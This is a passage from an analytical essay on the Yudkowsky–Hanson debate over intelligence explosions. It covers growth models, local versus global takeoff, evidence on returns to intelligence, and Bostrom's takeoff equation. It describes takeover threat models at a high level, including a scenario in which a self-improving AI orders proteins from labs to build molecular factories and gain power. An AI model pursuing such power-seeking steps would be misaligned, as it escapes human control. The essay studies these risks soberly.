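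Both points are correct, but they don't establish that Hanson's estimate is too low overall. He also left out factors that would slow growth. For example, a much better mind might still have to wait for a factory or the result of an experiment. Yudkowsky's list of omissions includes only factors that would speed growth.

### Three steps toward formality

Yudkowsky didn't expect more informal argument to settle the dispute over growth curves. He calls a theory formal to the extent that people can agree on what it predicts while disagreeing about whether it is true. He proposed three steps toward such a theory.

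In Step One, the modeller takes each position separately and turns it into growth curves that relate inputs, such as research or computing power, to outputs. The modeller also has to state which historical facts are supposed to rule out which curves, and how regular the curves should be. The output must follow from the input by calculation alone. Yudkowsky wanted a range of possible curves, some of which the evidence would eliminate, rather than the single curve that best fits the past.

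Chip design illustrates what this involves. Suppose each doubling of computing speed takes *d* times as much research as the one before. If research effort had been constant, regular doublings every 18 months would mean that *d* was 1. But Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research effort also grew exponentially, with a longer doubling time than computing power, which puts *d* between 1 and 2. Suppose *d* is 1.5 and a fixed number of software researchers, running on the chips they design, replace the human staff. Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes three quarters of the time. The doublings take 18 months, 13.5, 10.1 and so on, and infinitely many fit into 72 months. If *d* were 2, every doubling would take 18 months, and if it were 3, each would take 1.5 times as long as the last.

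Although this toy model leaves out factories and makes researchers faster but no smarter, it identifies a number that two people with opposite expectations could argue about. It also shows that one of Yudkowsky's arguments assumes a constant research staff. He suggests that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made less than exponential progress. But if the staff had tripled with every doubling of speed, *d* could be 3 and the human record would look just as steady. The historical growth of research effort therefore matters as much as the growth of computing power.

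Step Two would combine the separate positions in one model, so that anyone could build either man's view from the same parts. Its main product would be a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations seem to conflict with each assumption. Readers could see, for example, that one position needs a curve to bend sharply at the human level and another doesn't. The modeller would not yet say who was right.

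Step Three is much more ambitious, because it tries to establish what a reasonable person should believe. The modeller starts with a range of possibilities wide enough to include something close to the truth, and gives more weight to simple and regular curves. Bayesian updating then shifts weight toward the possibilities that best predicted the historical record. The updated weights give a probability for any question about the explosion, and making small changes to the model shows how fragile the answer is. Yudkowsky suggests checking the model against the past. If it can't reproduce the steadiness of Moore's law, it probably started out too uncertain.

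Even if all this went well, Yudkowsky expected mostly yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions, and no exact growth rates. He hoped to learn whether anything can be much more intelligent than a person, whether Good's argument holds, and whether an explosion would happen in one project or across the whole economy. He did not expect to learn when it would start, because that depends on too many unknowns. His median estimate of the date differed by 45 years from that of Carl Shulman, who had also taken part in the 2008 debate.

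Yudkowsky thought one of the answers would be that an AI would "go FOOM", though he guessed that early models were more likely to give no clear answer. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model gave the opposite answer, he probably couldn't help expecting to find a mistake in it. This shows how difficult Step Three would be, because somebody has to choose the initial range of curves and the weights, and people who already disagree are likely to choose differently. Yudkowsky points out that economists have many formal models of inflation and still argue about which fit the facts.

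When Yudkowsky announced the report, he hoped economists would take up the problem. He estimated that the whole programme would take a doctoral thesis or a funded team, and that Step One could be split into smaller projects. Later work has covered parts of the programme. Sotala's summary compares the two positions point by point, as Step Two requires, but in prose and without a shared set of curves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* comes closer to Step One because it states its assumptions as equations.

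### Would one project pull ahead?

Of the questions on Yudkowsky's list, he and Hanson disagreed most about whether a takeoff would be local or global. In a local takeoff, a single project improves so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, while in a global takeoff many projects advance together, even if the world as a whole changes very quickly. Hanson also expected fast growth, so they disagreed mostly about whether it would be concentrated in one project or spread across many.

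The effect of a head start depends on the shape of the growth curve. If two projects both double their ability every year and one is six months behind, the leader has always had half a doubling more. Its ability therefore stays 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times that of the other project, even as the absolute gap grows.

Now suppose that the leader's ability follows the hyperbolic curve 10/(10 − t), which becomes infinite after ten years. The follower is on the same curve six months later, at 10/(10.5 − t). The ratio between them is

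(10.5 − t)/(10 − t)

The leader's advantage is a factor of 1.05 at the start, 1.5 after nine years, 6 after 9.9 years and 51 after 9.99 years. It grows without limit even though the follower is never more than six months behind.

A constant ratio can still be large. If ability doubles every month, as in the slower version of Hanson's forecast, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64, and a one-year lead by a factor of 4,096. A curve that starts out hyperbolic doesn't have to produce an unlimited lead. In the earlier example with a minimum generation time of a month, growth settles at about 130-fold a year, and a six-month lead then puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 11. So exponential growth alone doesn't guarantee Hanson's balanced world, which also requires followers to gain from what the leader discovers.

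Yudkowsky agrees that such sharing is important. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily import existing knowledge. Human ancestors, by contrast, drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements crossed into the other species. A local takeoff is more likely if there are few leading projects, they keep their methods secret, and their systems are too different to exchange improvements. A global one is more likely if AIs can trade improvements freely and earn more by selling a discovery than by hiding it.

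Hanson had made a similar list in 2008 of what determines how far the leading firm gets ahead of its competitors. In his view, a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products narrow it. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were shared much more widely. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected the trend to continue.

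Hanson also asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another, in secret, until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and he asked why anyone should believe it of an AI project. Yudkowsky answered that the company's tools do too little of the work. If a tool accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance, making it 50 per cent better improves the team by only 2.5 per cent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25 per cent. Similarly, a company that makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and gets the rest from outside, gains just 0.5 per cent from becoming 50 per cent more productive. An AI that could do most of the thinking itself would gain much more from the same improvement.

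A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement objected that if investment worked like a chain reaction, whoever had the highest rate of return would already dominate the Earth. Yudkowsky replied, "Like... humans?", and added that a different type of financial organization had long since replaced medieval moneylenders. The reply works for species and types of organization, but less well for individual firms, which are closer to what a single AI project would be.

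Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected very high returns on cognitive reinvestment. If some trick turned an AI into a superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. But chess programs had begun to improve faster after their developers started publishing the code, which persuaded him that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He added that a global takeoff need not include people, since AIs could pass improvements to one another much more easily than to a human brain.

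### Hanson's replies of 2013 and 2014

In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson answered remarks that Yudkowsky had made the previous June, including the claim that Hanson had "one true analogy" and would not give it up. Hanson denied this and said he used the rise of humans, farming and industry only as a weak guide to how often growth speeds up, what causes it and who gains. He thought these cases suggested that such speedups are very rare, that each spread its gains more equally than the last, and that better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause.

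Hanson granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while the overall growth rate had jumped only three times. One more factor was therefore unlikely to cause a foom, unless what economists know about growth gave a special reason to expect it. The argument sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who predict a foom, but it depends on which factors count as the same kind. Someone who groups self-redesign with new crops and cheaper transport will think a foom very unlikely, but someone who groups it with the arrival of human brains will not. Choosing between these groupings leads back to reference class tennis.

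In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson returned to the question of locality. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he could not accept that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources would, within weeks, go from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, and that if better software makes it easier to write more software, everyone benefits and no single project gains an advantage. He added that a project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the revenue from selling them.

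Hanson's objection rests on his view that intelligence is the name people give to being good at many mental tasks, each of which relies on many specialised modules. To be much better across the board, he argued, a system needs thousands of better modules, which is too much for one small team. He compared the idea of inventing superintelligence in a single project to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square. Nine years as an AI researcher had also convinced him that a system's overall architecture matters much less than getting many details right. Muehlhauser quotes a later passage in which Hanson says that a local explosion looks like the plot of a super-villain comic book.

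Yudkowsky's arithmetic about tools gives a possible answer to Hanson's question about the source of the advantage. Outsiders benefit from feedback as strongly as the project does only if they have the same AI, or one nearly as good. If the project's own system does most of its research and nobody else has access to that system, only the project benefits from the feedback. The size of the advantage then depends on how much better the system is than its rivals when this begins, and how long the project can keep it private. Hanson expects the initial lead to be small and the private period to be short, because he thinks progress comes in many little pieces.

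Hanson still held this view in 2019, telling AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom arrives in large chunks. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has made that estimate look far too long, but the argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on it. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he offers firms as an example of superintelligences that already exist and improve only slowly. Firms pool the abilities of many people, but they can't redesign their employees' brains, which is the ability Yudkowsky's case depends on.

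## What do human evolution, chess and science show about returns to intelligence?

If each gain in intelligence required ten times the resources of the one before, self-improvement would stall however intelligent the first machine was. Yudkowsky thought the historical record counted strongly against such steeply diminishing returns. His main evidence concerns the brains of our ancestors, the strength of chess programs and the progress of science. None of these cases involves a mind redesigning itself, but they give some idea of how much extra brain tissue, selection, computing power or staff has increased ability so far.

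### Brain size and the energy budget

A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky credits most of the difference in intelligence to the brain's design. He therefore rejects a scaling law drawn from these two species, which would imply that quadrupling an ape's brain produces a human mind. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size were all that mattered, our ancestors would not have needed about five million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative, to *Homo sapiens*.

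He does infer from the fourfold growth that better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. His argument is about energy. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which the body could use for its immune system instead. If extra energy produced more surviving offspring in one than in the other, natural selection would shift energy towards it until the two returns were about equal. Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do its old work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were nearly useless, or extra neurons added hardly any thinking, the species would use the saved energy elsewhere and evolve a smaller brain. Hominids, the line that leads from apes to us, evolved much larger brains instead. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may use so many more of them that they spend more on lighting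 than before.

A small calculation shows what the argument rules out. Let N be a brain's size, measured by the energy it uses, c the cost of a unit of energy, and e the brain's efficiency, so that it does eN units of thinking. If the benefit of thinking is k log(eN), one more unit of energy adds k/N to the benefit, and selection favors the size at which this equals c, which is k/c. This size doesn't depend on e, so a more efficient brain stays as large as before. If the benefit rises as the square root of eN, the best size is proportional to e, and a fourfold gain in efficiency makes the brain four times as large. If the benefit approaches a ceiling, as B − k/(eN) does, the brain shrinks as efficiency rises.

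Logarithmic returns are therefore the borderline case, and a brain that grows as its design improves suggests returns better than logarithmic. Such returns could still diminish, as they do with a square root. The energy argument shows that each improvement in design raised the return on the next unit of brain, but not that a brain of fixed design gains more from its tenth unit than from its first.

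The argument also assumes that only the brain's efficiency changed. If hominids found richer food, energy became easier to get, so c fell and the formula k/c gives a larger brain even with logarithmic returns. If life in bigger groups made thinking more useful, k rose, which also gives a larger brain. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes how much a larger brain improves thinking from how much better thinking increases the number of offspring, and notes that John von Neumann had only one child. Fossil skulls reflect the combined effect of both returns.

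Comparing living people adds little evidence about the returns to brain size. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, but childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. Von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, but his brain was not twice as large. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that there has been no strong recent selection for size itself. The firmest result is that evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size on top of all the improvements in design. This counts against any theory in which every step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

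### How fast a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky sees no sign that the improvements in design took exponentially more evolution. In his example, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, an early human, and *Homo erectus* took 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had been ten times as hard, one would expect it to have taken much longer than the first. The obvious objection is that these are just the fossils that happen to have names, and nobody knows that the two steps were equally large. Yudkowsky replies, while admitting that his argument isn't rigorous, that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires all seem to progress at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

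A better objection is that time may be the wrong measure of how much selection acted on brains. People compete largely through their brains, whereas scorpions compete partly through their armour. If selection on brains became a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus*, the 1.8 million years since then could contain as much of that selection as all earlier animal history. The returns to each unit of selection could then have fallen sharply without changing the timeline.

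Yudkowsky answers with two formulas from population genetics. If a new mutation gives its bearer 1 + s times the average number of offspring, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it succeeds, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is 2 × 11.51/0.03, or 768 generations. The table shows how both figures change as the advantage shrinks, with 25 years to a generation.

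| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 0.003 | 0.6% | 7,675 | 190,000 |
| 0.0003 | 0.06% | 76,753 | 1.9 million |

A mutation with a tenth of the advantage is a tenth as likely to succeed and takes ten times as long to spread. At s = 0.0003, spreading would take longer than the period since *Homo erectus*. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but if the advantage of each new one had kept falling like this, brain evolution would almost have stopped. The formulas therefore rule out a steep fall in the reproductive value of successive improvements, however strongly selection favoured brains.

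Selection coefficients don't directly measure ability, which is what matters to someone designing an AI. If everyone prefers the cleverest available partner, a slight edge in cleverness can bring a large reproductive advantage. Successive mutations could then add less and less ability while the selection coefficient, s, stayed at 0.03. Yudkowsky grants that this could have happened to some degree, but he thinks that only a "baroque" reading of the record yields diminishing returns. He seems to dismiss the possibility too quickly. Rivalry within a species rewards being cleverer than one's neighbours, whatever the general level, so reproductive success in a social ape is probably a poor measure of absolute ability.

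He also argues that if returns to intelligence diminished, other species would be catching up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, and none dominates the rest. Similarly, chimpanzees should have been acquiring a simple language while our ancestors were developing grammar. But our ancestors did have close competitors. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that humans have caused the extinction of many species, including all other hominids. Humans may therefore lack a close rival because they eliminated the ones they had.

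### From natural selection to a self-improving machine

If the record is a straight line, each unit of selection added the same amount of intelligence. Yudkowsky adds feedback to this relationship, as he had done with Moore's law. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas a self-improving mind would improve at a rate that depends on its own ability. He concludes that such a mind would either get stuck early or "go FOOM".

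The equations give a milder result. Let W be all the work done so far on improving a mind, and let its ability A be proportional to W. If the mind works at a rate equal to its ability, then dW/dt = A, and ability grows exponentially. If A instead rises as W^1.1, the exponent p in the earlier power law is about 1.09, and growth is hyperbolic. Even a slight upward curve in the graph of ability against work therefore matters a good deal. The graph of brain size does curve upwards, but Yudkowsky says that stronger selection could explain all of the curve. If so, the underlying relationship is a straight line, and growth is exponential, whether fast or slow. That line also tracks brain volume, and nobody knows whether intelligence is proportional to volume.

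Reasoning from evolution to engineering adds more uncertainty. Engineers can consider a whole design at once and find solutions that evolution hardly ever reaches, such as the freely rotating wheel. Yudkowsky therefore expects each stage to be easier for them than it was for natural selection, although the relative difficulty of the stages may differ. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. This expectation is hard to check because AI did not develop in that order. Language models could write passable essays before any robot could forage like *Homo erectus*.

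### Gains that happen only once

Much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved comes from language and writing, which let knowledge build up across many people and centuries. The more of the difference this explains, the smaller the return on the modest change in the individual brain, even though achievements such as reaching the Moon make that return look enormous. If hominids crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, nobody can cross it again, and a further improvement in brains might bring nothing comparable.

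Yudkowsky replies that we may be only 1 per cent of the way past this threshold. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while AIs could copy complete skills to one another, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". He then gives the counter-argument that the first 1 per cent may be worth more than the other 99. A thousand people who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share perfectly might not outdo a hundred million who share a little. Against this, he points to the printing press, which only made an existing kind of sharing cheaper, yet the gains that followed it seem to have exceeded those from writing or speech.

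General intelligence itself may also be a one-time gain. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* supposes that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this candidate much weaker, because many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. He argues that such a person, if immortal, could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape but would still not understand linear algebra.

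He concludes that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that it would be strange if all the large ones were already behind us. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that the human level is a natural stopping point. But the gap between people and chimpanzees still can't be used to measure the return on a better brain, because we don't know how much of the gap is due to language. He admits that raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute such thresholds.

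### Correcting for planets without observers

The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom raised against Chalmers's evolutionary argument applies to this evidence too. In their example, we would find that evolution had produced us whether most planets with life produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10^1000 does.

How to correct for this depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone in the heads world is in one of those rooms, but only 1 per cent of people in the tails world are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence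 also favours worlds with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns about her room, and equally likely afterwards.

Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we can't tell whether intelligence evolves easily from the fact that we evolved, so we have to look for evidence that our existence did not guarantee.

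Abilities that evolved outside our own line are evidence of this sort. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Since then, octopuses, crows and elephants have separately evolved complex learning and tool use. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. The evolution of such abilities from primitive nerves was therefore probably not a rare accident, unless the common ancestor had some inconspicuous lucky feature that all these animals depend on.

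The date at which intelligence evolved on Earth provides another check. Hanson imagined people who have one hour to pick five locks, some of which would normally take ten or a hundred hours. Among the lucky few who finish, each hard lock takes about the same amount of time, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. An evolutionary step is hard in this sense if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of roughly 5.5 billion, so intelligence appeared about 80 per cent of the way through. If intelligence required seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of the planets that completed them would have done so as early as ours. With more steps, such an early arrival would be even less likely.

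With seven hard steps, the typical gap between them is hundreds of millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky goes further and considers the final stretch, from *Australopithecus* to us, too short to be a plausible hard step. His conclusion follows if the step could only begin once *Australopithecus* existed. But if other clever animals had been about as close to it for far longer, one rare innovation, such as grammatical language, may have taken a very long time to evolve. The argument about one-time gains requires only one such step. A step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers, however, and machines that converse fluently have already passed the language step.

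### Chess programs

In chess, unlike in the fossil record, the output (playing strength) is measured and the input (computing power) is roughly known. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second. He gives Deep Rybka 3, a 2008 program, a rating of 3,202 on a desktop computer running at 2.4 billion. A lead of 500 points means an expected score of about 95 per cent. The newer program was therefore much stronger, with about a fifth of the computing power. He concludes that chess algorithms had improved much faster than hardware, although chess enthusiasts put in far less effort than Intel did.

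The figures don't support such an exact comparison. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) lists the desktop machine at 2.4 gigahertz, so the 2.4 billion may be its clock speed. Each of its four cores could do several operations per clock cycle, which would put its real capacity above Deep Blue's figure. But Deep Blue did most of its searching on 480 purpose-built chess chips, which a count of floating-point operations leaves out. The two ratings also come from different sets of opponents.

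Ending the comparison at Deep Rybka 3 also makes progress look especially fast. Grace found that nearly all the progress in chess ratings between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump, when this program took the lead. The Swedish list that gives its rating as 3,202 moved to faster computers at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Other lists show a large jump without a change in hardware, which suggests that much of the gain did not come from the faster computers. Over four decades the best programs gained about 50 points a year, and Grace's very noisy estimates are consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain.

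Grace's data also weaken the claim about shared chess code that had moved Yudkowsky towards Hanson's view. Houdini was then the top-rated program, and its author said that open-source programs had helped him greatly. But Grace found decades of steady progress, a jump in 2008, and no later acceleration that sharing could explain.

In chess, the returns to faster hardware are logarithmic when measured in rating points, but follow a power law when measured in odds of winning. By one estimate, a program needs to run about six times as fast to look one move further ahead. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level of search added about 200 points in the range from 1,400 to 2,000, and less above that. At 200 points per level, each doubling of speed adds about 77 points, so exponential growth in computing power gives linear growth in rating. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning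 by ten, so each doubling of speed multiplies the odds by about 1.56, and the odds rise as computing power to the power 0.64. Grace suggests that predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate probably requires measuring outputs in the same way as inputs. This is impossible for chess, since playing well doesn't produce faster computers or better programmers.

### Other algorithms and other uses of computing power

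MIRI published Grace's survey in order to shed light on the questions that Yudkowsky had raised. Apart from machine learning, its main results are these:

| Problem | Rate of improvement | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (can a logical formula be true?) | 5–15% a year in competitions | not estimated |
| Chess | 50 rating points a year | about half |
| Go | one handicap stone a year | about half |
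| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Mixed integer programming (planning and scheduling) | speed doubled each year | none (same hardware throughout) |

Grace estimates that, overall, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. Yudkowsky had written that better hardware usually contributes less to AI than better software, but in Grace's survey, published in the same year by the same institute, hardware contributed about as much or more. The survey may still overstate the contribution of algorithms, since researchers had drawn attention to the planning and physics cases because the software had improved so much. It also measures mostly outputs, so it can't establish how much research each improvement took, which one would need to know to work out what faster researchers could do.

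Machine learning looked the least promising. Gains in percentage accuracy were slowing, and in two studies of speech transcription, the error rate fell linearly as training data grew exponentially. Perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech, according to an extrapolation. AI Impacts later added a note that the survey stops in 2013 and that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

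Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that linear gains required exponential increases in computing power. According to MIT News, computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields. A tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. At that rate, a full degree of improvement would require a thousand times as much computing power, and two degrees a million times as much. Algorithms also improved over the same years, so computing power's share of the improvement is less certain than the overall pattern.

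The case for an intelligence fizzle starts from this relation between input and output, which holds in fields that people care about, but the relation alone doesn't show that a self-improvement loop would fizzle. Suppose ability is the logarithm of computing power, C. If a system adds computing power at a rate proportional to its ability, the result is the slow growth of the earlier example with logarithmic returns. If the percentage growth rate of computing power is instead proportional to the system's ability, then dC/dt = C log C, the curve that overtakes every exponential. Thompson and colleagues measured how computing power affects weather forecasts and chess, but telling which case applies also requires knowing how greater ability affects the growth of computing power.

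### More players and more scientists

In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a team called the World. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky counts about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) on Kasparov's side and nearly 10^18 on the other. The World played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but it still lost with roughly ten thousand times as many synapses. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human minds combine badly, since people can share their analysis only by talking. A team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill to every member.

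He later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the World's discussion forum during the game, and that this weakens the evidence "substantially". The game then provides little evidence, because only Kasparov knew what the other side was planning. Most of his opponents were also much weaker players, so the game doesn't show what five thousand grandmasters could do, let alone what a second Kasparov would add to the first.

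The number of scientific papers published each year doubles roughly every 27 years, so it was about 2.8 times as large in 2010 as in 1970. Yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that productivity growth in the United States fell from 0.75 per cent a year to 0.25 per cent after the early 1970s. His own impression is that real progress continues at a nearly constant rate however many scientists there are.

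Yudkowsky considers several explanations. Problems may be getting harder at about the rate at which science hires people. Discoveries may have to come one after another, which leaves extra staff with nothing useful to do. Or people and institutions may be at fault, because old scientists cling to old theories, funders back the wrong work, and each organization seems to have room for only a few "heroes". The first two obstacles would also limit AIs, but the third would not necessarily limit a single AI that expands onto more hardware. Yudkowsky prefers the third explanation, though he says that the sociology of science isn't his field.

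The evidence from science is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case. Someone who believes in steeply diminishing returns would predict that progress stays roughly constant even with many more researchers, and Yudkowsky himself calls this "sublogarithmic returns". He has to blame institutions to keep it from counting against an explosion, and he supports that with anecdotes, such as ten-person companies that seem as inventive as firms of ten thousand. Economists later put firmer numbers on the argument by estimating research productivity.

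He uses the same inefficiencies to argue that an AI could overtake civilization sooner than civilization's size suggests. Seven billion brains, each with 100 trillion synapses firing 100 times a second, perform nearly 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, scientists spend time on sleep and paperwork, every student has to relearn what others know, and a brain uses its computing power inefficiently on tasks it did not evolve for. Given all this, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete. Each adjustment is reasonable, but he doesn't quantify most of them, and an AI would have some overheads of its own.

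### What happened to protein folding and to software's lead over hardware

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, a self-improving AI first exhausts the gains it can make quickly. By then it can solve a problem that had occupied biologists for decades, predicting a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It designs new proteins, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that can make them within about three days, and uses the results to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky treated protein structure prediction as a threshold beyond which an AI would have great power over the material world.

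Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the protein structure prediction problem in 2020. In a blind competition, it predicted most of the test structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It did nothing else and did not improve itself, and its designers trained it on structures that biologists had already worked out. Yudkowsky was right that computation on existing data might solve the problem without new instruments. But solving it didn't take an advanced general AI, and molecular factories have not followed. He already knew of a similar case in chess, where programs beat the best players in a way that carried over to nothing else. Solving structure prediction can therefore no longer serve as the milestone in his scenario, though he allowed that an AI might find some other route to power.

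The episode also bears on Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson. His picture of a global takeoff includes several groups reaching 88 and 90 per cent of a solution at nearly the same time. DeepMind instead finished the competition far ahead of the other groups, but its lead was short. By the following summer, a group at the University of Washington had a system that came close.

Yudkowsky wrote that most of the story in AI "has always been about software", and he thought it pointless to predict AI from graphs of computing power. There was already evidence against this view. Grace quotes a 2013 email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about an image-recognition contest in which the winning program had an error rate of 15 per cent, against 25 for its rivals. LeCun attributed the win to a well-established method that ran very efficiently on graphics chips, together with a large dataset and eight months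 of trying out tricks. Larger training runs later achieved much more than Yudkowsky's emphasis on software would suggest. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters. Given a few examples, it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not.

Yudkowsky had not ruled this out. He wrote that an AI design might take off merely because someone ran it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power, as a reactor goes critical when engineers add more of the same bricks. He also argued that better algorithms and more hardware each raise the return on the other. That argument has held up better than his ranking of the two. Both GPT models used the transformer, a network design from 2017, and training runs of that size would have been worth much less without it.

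## What does Bostrom's equation say about the speed of takeoff?

The records of chess, brains and science give some idea of how far extra resources have raised ability, but they don't show how long an explosion would take. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how long it would take to get from the first machine with roughly human-level intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. He kept this separate from the question of when human-level machines will arrive, since someone could think they are a century away and still expect the remaining steps to take only an afternoon.

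In Bostrom's picture, takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult of 2014 who has access to the usual information and tools. Later, it matches the combined ability of all humanity in 2014. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond that. Bostrom distinguishes three takeoff speeds by duration and describes what people could do during each.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
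|---|---|---|
| Slow | decades or centuries | train experts, negotiate treaties, try one approach after another |
| Moderate | months or years | use systems that already exist, but not develop new ones |
| Fast | minutes, hours or days | little beyond what they had prepared in advance |

Bostrom's durations for fast and moderate takeoffs leave out a takeoff of several weeks, which he counts as fast in his next chapter. The classes also describe only how quickly the machine's intelligence grows, and the world around it may change at a different speed. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, stresses this difference and argues that a fast takeoff would disrupt the world less than a slow one if the designers had given the machines the right values.

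Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent outside myth and religion. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, and he organises his reasons around an equation.

### Effort divided by difficulty

The equation is

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

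or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. This is narrower than Yudkowsky's use of the phrase for a general ability to steer the future. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If 100 researcher-years raise a system's score by 10 points, its recalcitrance is 10 researcher-years a point.

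Recalcitrance can rise or fall as work goes on. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, which starts out easy because the corners and edges are easy to find. It then gets harder, then easier again near the end because few places are left for the remaining pieces.

He divides optimization power by where it comes from:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

O(system) is the work the machine does on itself, and O(project) is the work of the team building it. O(world) includes only the outside work that benefits this system, such as a chip company's progress that the project can use. O(world) is close to zero for a project that works in isolation, even though its computers and ideas originally came from the rest of the world.

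The *crossover* is the point at which O(system) exceeds the other two terms combined. From then on, the machine drives most of its own improvement. Bostrom notes that the machine may reach this point gradually, by overtaking its developers at one design task after another. O(system) is already above zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has helped write the code for new AI systems, found a faster way to multiply matrices and run experiments to improve other systems.

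### The two worked cases

In the simpler of Bostrom's two cases, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the machine does all the work of improving itself, with an effort equal to its intelligence, I. Then dI/dt = I/k, which gives exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69k. Bostrom says this time depends on the scenario and could be seconds if the improvements are purely electronic.

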